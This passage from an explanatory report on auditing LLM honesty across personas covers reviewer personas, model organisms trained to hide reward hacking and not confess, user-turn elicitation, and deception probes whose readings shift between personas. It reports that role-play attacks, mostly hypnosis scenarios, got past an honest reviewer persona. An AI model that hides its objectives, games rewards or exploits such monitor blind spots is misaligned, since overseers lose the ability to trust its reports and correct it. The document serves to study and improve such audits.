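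The results favour shared knowledge because the adapter's training data did not mention any of the invented biases. In one version, all the data came from ordinary Llama, which had not been trained on them. The honest persona must have drawn its knowledge of the biases from the model organism's own parameters. The written reviews are better evidence of this than the accuracy figures, because they often named the bias behind an answer and in many cases cited the fictional Oxford study in which it supposedly appeared.

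Dietz and colleagues also switched the adapter on in an empty conversation, so the honest persona had no answer to examine for clues. When they asked about its behaviour in other languages, it said that it asks for tips in German and pays excessive compliments in Chinese. The two personas shared knowledge of the biases behind the reward hacking, but the honest persona described them, whereas the Assistant had denied its reward hacking every time.

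This is evidence that personas can draw on the same stored knowledge, but it is a limited test of shared belief because the information concerned the model's own training and the honest persona, unlike Aristotle, had no competing view of the world. The experiment also cannot show whether honesty spreads from one persona to another, since its design prevents that.

### How much of the 96% reflects inside knowledge

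The 96% figure is probably somewhat inflated, because Dietz and colleagues tried two to four review prompts for each version and reported the best result. The choice of prompt changed the result by less than one percentage point with training data from ordinary Llama, but by up to nine points with data from the model organism. They also trained each version only once, so the results don't show how much accuracy would vary between runs.

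Some of the biases are visible in the answers themselves, since ordinary Llama flagged 46.1% of the biased answers without inside knowledge or training as a reviewer. The 50-point gap between it and the honest persona therefore combines the effects of reviewing practice and inside knowledge. A fairer comparison would give ordinary Llama the same adapter training and have it review the same answers.

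Dietz and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. They trained one reviewer on Gemma's own answers and another on answers from a Qwen model. They then mismatched the system prompts and answers, so that an answer written under a neutral prompt appeared after a biased prompt and vice versa. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for the first reviewer and 4.5 for the second. Gemma could not remember any intentions behind Qwen's answers, so Dietz and colleagues attribute the 4.5 points to surface clues and the remaining 4.7 to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. They describe the split as approximate, and it comes from a different model and task, so it doesn't show that half of the 96% is due to surface clues.

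The adapter may also affect the activations the honest persona uses. In the most accurate versions, the model processes the whole conversation again with the adapter on, so the activations for the Assistant's answer differ somewhat from those that produced it. When Dietz and colleagues kept the earlier activations unchanged, overall accuracy fell to 84.8% with data from ordinary Llama and 87.3% with data from the model organism. The model organism version still flagged 96.6% of biased answers, but it passed only 78.0% of clean ones. This weakens the claim that the honest persona simply reads the Assistant's thoughts. However, keeping the activations fixed also stops the adapter from learning to amplify useful information in them, so the lower accuracy does not show that the information is missing.

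Even the honest persona sometimes described a bias correctly, argued that exploiting it was legitimate, and passed the answer, so its verdicts did not always reflect the biases it had identified. It was also very poor at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, in which case an honest persona would have no lie to report.

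Role-play could also undermine the honest persona. In 30 attempts to make the Assistant produce harmful content, the honest persona never approved a harmful answer. But attacks that targeted the honest persona succeeded after about four attempts on average, mostly through role-play about hypnosis. A sentence in the review prompt about noticing the attack stopped it for at least 50 attempts on Qwen but made no difference on Gemma.

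Others have yet to confirm the 96% figure. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites it when discussing earlier work, but uses a different method, Introspection Adapters, as the baseline for its main experiments. That method trains one adapter on many model organisms and applies it to new models. Across seven hidden behaviours in Qwen3-14B, the rate of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%. Where it was near zero, the models confidently described the wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time.

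Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapter detected all seven behaviours and produced about half as many false descriptions. They find the direction in activation space that distinguishes a model's processing of its fine-tuning data from its processing of ordinary prompts, then train an adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. They think a model otherwise tends to make stock claims about being a helpful and harmless assistant. If so, the Assistant's usual way of describing itself can hide a behaviour even when the model has the information to report it.

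### Traits spread to similar characters

None of these methods measured how far an Assistant's honesty spreads to other personas, but experiments with other traits give some idea of what to expect. *Story Imprinting* (2026) examines how models pick up traits from fictional people. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on stories about two kinds of human character. In these stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters started talking about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn.

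In ordinary chats afterwards, the Assistant used the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. The paper calls this the *affinity effect*. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the pattern reversed. The model had therefore learned both habits and connected each to a kind of character. In another experiment, prompts made the persona more like a character in the stories by adding sarcasm, lists and French one after another. The persona's use of that character's habit mostly increased as these traits accumulated.

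The effect extends to harmful behavior. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helpful character giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The Assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones.

Opinions can spread in the same way. In one set of stories, characters linked to elite universities argued that future generations should come first, while those linked to less prestigious ones argued that people alive today should. GPT-4.1 then favoured future generations in 54.8% of its free-form answers, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned the universities at random. Swapping the two groups' positions lowered the figure to 21.1%. The questions were about moral priorities, so these results do not show that a model's factual beliefs spread between characters.

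If honesty spreads in the same way, training the Assistant should affect consultants and reviewers, who are close to it on Lu and colleagues' map of personas, more than ghosts or con artists. The characters least like the Assistant would then benefit least, and they are the ones an auditor has most reason to worry about. This is an extrapolation, because the main experiments in *Story Imprinting* did not test honesty, and they measured how story characters affect personas, not how the Assistant affects other characters. The affinity effect was also much weaker in a base model when the researchers mixed the stories with text similar to pretraining data.

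The results also complicate the persona selection model. A story about a stranger who talks about bees gives no direct evidence about the Assistant, yet the Assistant changed. The paper's alternative explanation is that a model repeats a learned response whenever its internal state is similar enough to the one in which it learned it. On this account, honesty training could affect other personas without providing any evidence about them. Its effect on the salesman would depend on how closely the model's internal state when it speaks as the salesman resembles its state when it speaks as the Assistant.

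### Training the Assistant to keep a secret

Developers sometimes want the Assistant to withhold information, which can conflict with honesty training. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that has to keep its system prompt confidential. It could answer questions about the prompt with "I don't know" or "I can't say". Both protect the secret, but "I don't know" is false. The persona selection model predicts that training on the false answer will shift the Assistant towards characters who are more willing to lie, so Marks and colleagues recommend training on "I can't say". They present this as a consequence of their theory, not as an experimental result.

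The same reasoning raises a concern about self-report fine-tuning. Its examples show an Assistant that admits its errors when asked, but that also answers half of the questions falsely. A user's request can change what such examples imply. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who is praised for playing a bully in a school play and learns to be a good actor, not a bully. Similarly, training on insecure code no longer causes broad misalignment if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. If prompts explicitly ask for honesty, honest answers could likewise become evidence that the Assistant follows instructions, and it might be less honest when nobody asks it to be.

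Training on a false "I don't know" could also make the model switch to a persona who doesn't know the answer, as in the 2024 Olympics example. Honesty training would not recover the answer in that case, because that persona is already telling the truth when it says it doesn't know.

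## How to design an honesty audit under each picture

An auditor who accepts the shared-belief picture still can't assume that one validated detector is enough for all of a model's personas. Even if the personas share a single world model, none of the usual tools relies on that common store of facts alone. The table shows which of the four sharing claims must hold for a tool developed on the Assistant to keep working on another persona.

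| Tool | Same stored knowledge | Same truth direction | Same threshold | Same link from belief to assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe | yes | yes | for verdicts, but not for ranking | no |
| Deception probe | no | no | no, but its own threshold must carry over | no |
| Latent-knowledge reporter | yes | yes, or some other shared encoding | for yes-or-no answers | no |
| Honesty training | yes, if all personas are to report the same facts | no | no | yes |

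Under the shared-belief picture, personas are guaranteed to share only the stored knowledge. For a truth probe to work across personas, they must also share the probe's direction and usually its threshold, and either can change while the other stays the same. In the character-trained models of Sturgeon and colleagues, the threshold was the bigger problem.

The inference is weakest for deception probes, because none of the four claims is about deception. Two personas could agree on every fact and still represent deception differently. Honesty training depends on how beliefs affect what a persona asserts, and under the shared-belief picture this varies between personas.

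### What an auditor would do under each picture

If beliefs are shared, an auditor can learn what the model represents as true by studying one trusted persona, usually the Assistant. Other personas may still need their own thresholds, but the auditor doesn't have to establish their beliefs separately. A persona that conceals something is also less of an obstacle, because any cooperative persona can supply the missing information. Suppose the used-car salesman has read an inspection report and tells a buyer that the brakes are fine. The auditor can give the same report to a mechanic persona. If the mechanic says that the brakes are worn, the salesman's statement contradicts what the model represents as true. The reviewer persona that Dietz and colleagues trained is a more elaborate version of this mechanic.

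If beliefs are persona-specific, the mechanic's answer is evidence only of what the mechanic believes. The salesman may have read the same report and concluded that the brakes will last another year. The auditor therefore has to validate each tool in each persona and establish what that persona believes before calling any of its statements a lie.

The auditor also has to know which persona is active. A model's position on the Assistant Axis gives some warning when it drifts away from the Assistant, but Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models. They also think a single linear direction probably doesn't capture the Assistant.

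An auditor who wrongly assumes shared beliefs will accuse sincere personas of lying and trust lie detectors that have stopped working. One who wrongly assumes persona-specific beliefs may excuse a real lie because the persona supposedly believed it. Without independent evidence of what the persona believes, the auditor could excuse any lie this way.

### The auditing game and the user's turn

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested auditors with a game. They gave a model a reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

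The same research introduced a way to question a model outside the Assistant persona. A chat model normally writes only the Assistant's side of a conversation, but an auditor can insert the marker that opens a user's turn and let the model write the user's message. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes the underlying hypothesis that a model may be more likely to reveal a secret when it writes the user's side. In the paper's illustration, the model writes a user who asks the Assistant never to reveal something and then states the secret. Training a model to conceal something usually means training the Assistant's replies, so the concealment may not extend to user messages the model writes.

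The teams' success reflects everything they tried, so it does not show how much this technique contributes. Sheshadri and colleagues measured the contribution separately. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. All 56 play a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Further training taught them not to confess.

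An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows the results for the ordinary chat tools alone and for four tools added to them. In the "varied" versions, another model generated many different inputs for the agent to use.

| Added tool | What the audited model writes | Successful runs |
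|---|---|---|
| None | PRISM-4's replies | 35.5% |
| Varied text completion | plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Varied user turns | the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Varied prefilling | PRISM-4's replies, continuing from words chosen for it | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | PRISM-4's replies, with activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

Writing the user's turn helped only when the agent was given varied inputs. When the agent had to think of its own inputs, text completion, user turns and prefilling all succeeded 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than ordinary chat. Prefilling also did almost as well as user turns, although PRISM-4 was still the speaker. Much of the gain therefore came from trying many inputs rather than from leaving the persona.

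Having a model write the user's messages can reveal behaviour that ordinary questioning misses. Some models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic. Ordinary questioning rarely uncovered this, and tools that read activations did not help. When the models wrote the user's messages, however, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditing agent then compared how the models treated people from different AI companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and in 14 of 16 on one trained on conversations.

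The result for the conversation-trained model is more informative. Sheshadri and colleagues trained it to predict only PRISM-4's messages, so it had no direct practice at writing the user's. Information it picked up while learning PRISM-4's replies evidently affected what it wrote for the user. This is good evidence for shared stored knowledge, at least about the model's own training.

It is much weaker evidence for shared beliefs, because both pictures allow a model to reproduce its training data in another voice. The invented users resembled those in the training conversations but did not state that PRISM-4 flatters Anthropic's researchers, so the agent had to work out why they mattered. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of document-trained models, probably because it also resembled their training data, which described PRISM-4 in plain text.

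The technique also failed on the models that were hardest to audit. These models had been trained on conversations, and their concealment training had explicitly penalised confessions. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Honesty steering made matters worse because the steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. A persona's confession is therefore not necessarily reliable, because the persona may be one that tends to confess whether or not the confession is true.

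### Whether interpretability audits will stay workable

Questioning a model in different voices requires no access to its activations. Whether auditors can also rely on activations is a matter of dispute, and the persona selection model gives some grounds for optimism. Marks and colleagues offer three:

- *Familiar causes.* Dangerous behaviour should come from traits that people recognise, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, so auditors know roughly what to look for.
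- *Reused representations.* When the Assistant deceives somebody, the model should represent this much as it represents deceptive people in its pretraining text. Researchers can use that text to find the relevant activations.
- *Active traits.* The model has to represent the Assistant's character while it produces the Assistant's words. In emergently misaligned models, for example, researchers have found active representations of harmful personas.

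All three depend on how much of a model's behaviour comes from personas. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals outside any persona, although they had not noticed the persona selection model becoming less useful during 2025.

They also point out that the evidence for reused representations may be biased. If representations left over from pretraining are easier to interpret than new ones, researchers will mostly find the old ones. One study found that fewer than 1% of a model's features were specific to the post-trained version, but such features often concern refusals and responses to false information, so they matter more to an honesty audit than most other features do.

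The main objection is that a representation can be easy to find and still change its meaning between personas. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and wrote a harmless version of each. They added a compliant answer to every request and scored the answers with a preference probe trained on the Assistant. With Gemma-3-27B speaking as the Assistant, harmful answers scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on average. Under an evil persona, they scored 1.15 points higher. A probe on a separate text-embedding model, given the same conversations but not Gemma's activations, did not show this reversal.

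Adding the direction to the model's activations made the evil persona more evil in open-ended answers, but did not measurably change how evil the Assistant was. Gilg and colleagues warn that deception probes could have a similar problem, because researchers fit them on some set of personas and real deception may come from a very different persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* raises the same concern about probes for character traits.

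These results are compatible with the three grounds for optimism. Marks and colleagues argue that auditors will be able to find representations of deceit, whereas the results on personas concern what those representations indicate once the speaker changes. Reuse from pretraining could help auditors work out what they indicate. If the model represents the Assistant's deceit in the same way as that of the many liars in its training text, auditors can test a probe on a wide range of deceptive characters.

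But getting a model to play those characters can be difficult. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract directions for 53 traits from two open-weight models. They prompted each model to show a trait and then to avoid it, and took the difference between the average activations. This failed for "evil" on gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write any evil examples. A direction taken from a fine-tuned variant worked in the original model, although some refusals remained in its written reasoning.

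An auditor could use a similar variant to validate a deception probe on characters that the released model refuses to play. This assumes that the fine-tuning has not changed the representation. The auditor would need to test this, because the preference probes of Gilg and colleagues barely transferred to a version of Qwen fine-tuned to play a sadist.

Anthropic already uses probes in its pre-release audits. Marks and colleagues write that it builds and monitors probes for traits its researchers choose, including deception and evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. They cite the system card, or safety report, for Claude 4.5, an older generation of models, and do not mention which personas the researchers used to validate the probes. Outside auditors have had fewer options. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* notes that in 2025 they could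 generally only send text to an unreleased model and read its outputs.

### Finding lies to test a detector on

To validate a deception probe in a new persona, researchers need examples in which they know the persona is lying. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have enough clear examples even for the Assistant.

Smith and colleagues discuss a scenario from the MASK benchmark where the model plays a secret agent guarding classified documents. The President asks whether there has been a breach, and the agent has a reason to hide one. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's posture and the adrenaline in his veins, as a novelist might. This answer would count as dishonest under MASK. But when Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had likely written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It seems to have treated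 the scenario as fiction. If so, it was not trying to deceive anybody.

A different prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and this appeared to change what Gemini believed. Smith and colleagues found it very difficult to make Gemini drop that identity, whereas it almost always abandoned the MASK characters when told "You can stop roleplaying now." Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen. Labeling either the secret agent's statement or Gemini's claim to be Qwen a lie would therefore be doubtful, because the first may be an open performance and the second may be sincere.

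Smith and colleagues considered several ways around the problem:

- *Detect known falsehoods instead of deceit.* This removes the need to establish an intention, but researchers still have to establish a belief, and it is unclear how to treat role-play.
- *Use the model's written reasoning.* A stated plan to deceive is strong evidence. But if researchers use only such cases, they cannot tell whether a detector also works on deception that the model never puts into words.
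- *Train a model organism to hold a known belief.* Researchers then have to check that the training worked, and checking is as hard as it was for the original model.
- *Study agents at work.* An action that contradicts a statement is good evidence of what the speaker believed, but realistic tasks also allow more innocent explanations.
- *Test on simple lies and hope that the detector generalises.* It might, but nobody can confirm this without clear examples of the more serious kind.

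An auditor has to repeat more of this work if beliefs are persona-specific, because both belief and intention must be established for every new persona. If beliefs are shared, evidence that the model knows a fact as the Assistant also counts when it plays the salesman, so only the salesman's intention remains in doubt. The auditor can make the task easier under either picture by giving the persona an explicit motive and a choice that can reveal what it believes. If the salesman tells the buyer that the brakes are fine but picks another car to drive home himself, his choice is evidence that he did not believe what he said.

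### What per-persona validation is worth

An auditor who is unsure which picture is right can weigh the effort of validating a detector in each persona against the harm of missing a deception. The numbers in this example are invented.

An audit covers 20 personas besides the Assistant. Validating the detector costs $5,000 per persona, or $100,000 in total. There is a 2% chance that one of these personas will carry out a serious deception, and missing it would cost $50 million. A detector validated only on the Assistant misses 35% of deceptions by other personas if beliefs are shared, because some thresholds shift, and 80% if beliefs are persona-specific. One validated on every persona misses 30% in either case.

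Let q be the probability that beliefs are persona-specific. The expected costs are

Assistant only: 0.02 × $50 million × [0.35(1 − q) + 0.80q] = $350,000 + $450,000q

every persona: 0.02 × $50 million × 0.30 + $100,000 = $400,000

| Probability that beliefs are persona-specific | Expected cost, Assistant only | Expected cost, every persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $350,000 | $400,000 |
| 10% | $395,000 | $400,000 |
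| 30% | $485,000 | $400,000 |
| 60% | $620,000 | $400,000 |

Validating every persona is the better choice once q exceeds about 11%, so an auditor who thinks beliefs are probably shared could still have good reason to do it. The case for validation is stronger if detectors can also fail badly under shared beliefs, for instance because the truth direction has rotated.

The answer depends at least as much on the stakes. If the chance of a serious deception were 0.2% instead of 2%, validating all 20 personas would save only $50,000 in expected losses and cost $100,000, even if beliefs were certainly persona-specific.

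Validating only some personas may be best. Suppose five of the 20 personas account for 80% of the risk and q is 30%. Validating those five costs $25,000 and prevents $148,000 in expected losses, while validating the other 15 costs $75,000 and prevents only $37,000.

The example leaves out the consequences of false alarms and assumes that the auditor has correct labels for validation. Those labels are probably the main expense. Zeng and colleagues estimate that testing a single trait thoroughly takes about 10 GPU-hours, which costs little compared with the staff time needed to establish what 20 characters believe and when they are lying.

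### A protocol for either picture

An auditor can use the following procedure without first deciding which picture is correct. It combines checks that different researchers have used separately, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. **Choose the personas.** The list should include the characters that users commonly request, those that the product's own system prompts create, and several that are very unlike the Assistant. It should also include long conversations, because the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found developed as a conversation went on. If the model refuses to play a character, the auditor should record this as a gap in the audit.

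2. **Put known-answer control statements inside each persona.** Some should be claims that the persona and the Assistant both accept, and some should be claims that both reject. These show whether the probe still ranks statements correctly and where its threshold should be. A separate set should cover claims on which the two disagree. The controls have to follow the same prompt and the same amount of conversation as the statements under investigation. Some must also concern the topic of the conversation, since a probe can be accurate on general facts and wrong about chakras.

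3. **Add lies and honest performances.** The salesman should have a fact that he demonstrably knows and a reason to hide it. In other conversations, he should have the same fact and a reason to disclose it. The auditor should also include scenes in which the user has asked for a fictional liar, to find out how often the detector flags an innocent performance.

4. **Test behaviour as well as activations.** The auditor challenges the persona's claim, asks a question whose answer depends on it, tells the model to stop role-playing, and gives the persona a task in which a false belief would lead to a different action. To test for an intention to deceive, the auditor can also change what the listener appears to know and see whether the statement changes.

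5. **Question other speakers.** These can include the Assistant in a fresh conversation, a reviewer persona, and the model writing the user's turn. If their answers conflict with the persona's, the auditor has a lead to investigate with the tests in step 4, but does not yet have proof of a lie.

6. **Report the worst persona.** Results should include the lowest accuracy for any persona, along with the average and the number of controls used.

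Probes and behavioural tests are most useful together, because each can mislead on its own. The next table gives a first interpretation of each possible result when the persona makes a false claim that the Assistant would reject. It assumes the probe has passed the checks in step 2.

| Probe score for the claim | Behaviour under challenge and in later reasoning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
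| false | abandons the claim | role-play, with the Assistant's belief still in place |
| true | keeps to the claim | a belief specific to the persona |
| true | abandons the claim | text in the context has changed the probe's reading without producing a stable belief |
| false | keeps to the claim | a committed performance, a trained response or a lie |

Only the last combination suggests deception, and the auditor still needs the tests for intention to rule out a performance or a trained response. A persona may also produce different combinations on different topics. For example, an Aristotle persona could have its own belief about the heavens but share the Assistant's belief about the location of Athens. The auditor should therefore record results by topic rather than assign the whole persona to one picture.

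Reporting the probe's result for its worst persona matters because an average can hide it. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues tested on Gemma 3 27B did well on average but far worse for the wizard. If a deployed model often played wizards, the probe would give much less protection than its average suggests. However, the lowest of 15 or 20 results may be low partly by chance, so the auditor should test that persona again with new statements before concluding that the probe fails on it.

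The number of controls limits what an auditor can conclude. If a detector flags none of 300 independent honest answers from one persona, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the detector's false-alarm rate for that persona is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1% for every one of 20 personas, the auditor needs about 600 honest answers from each, or 12,000 altogether, with no false alarms.
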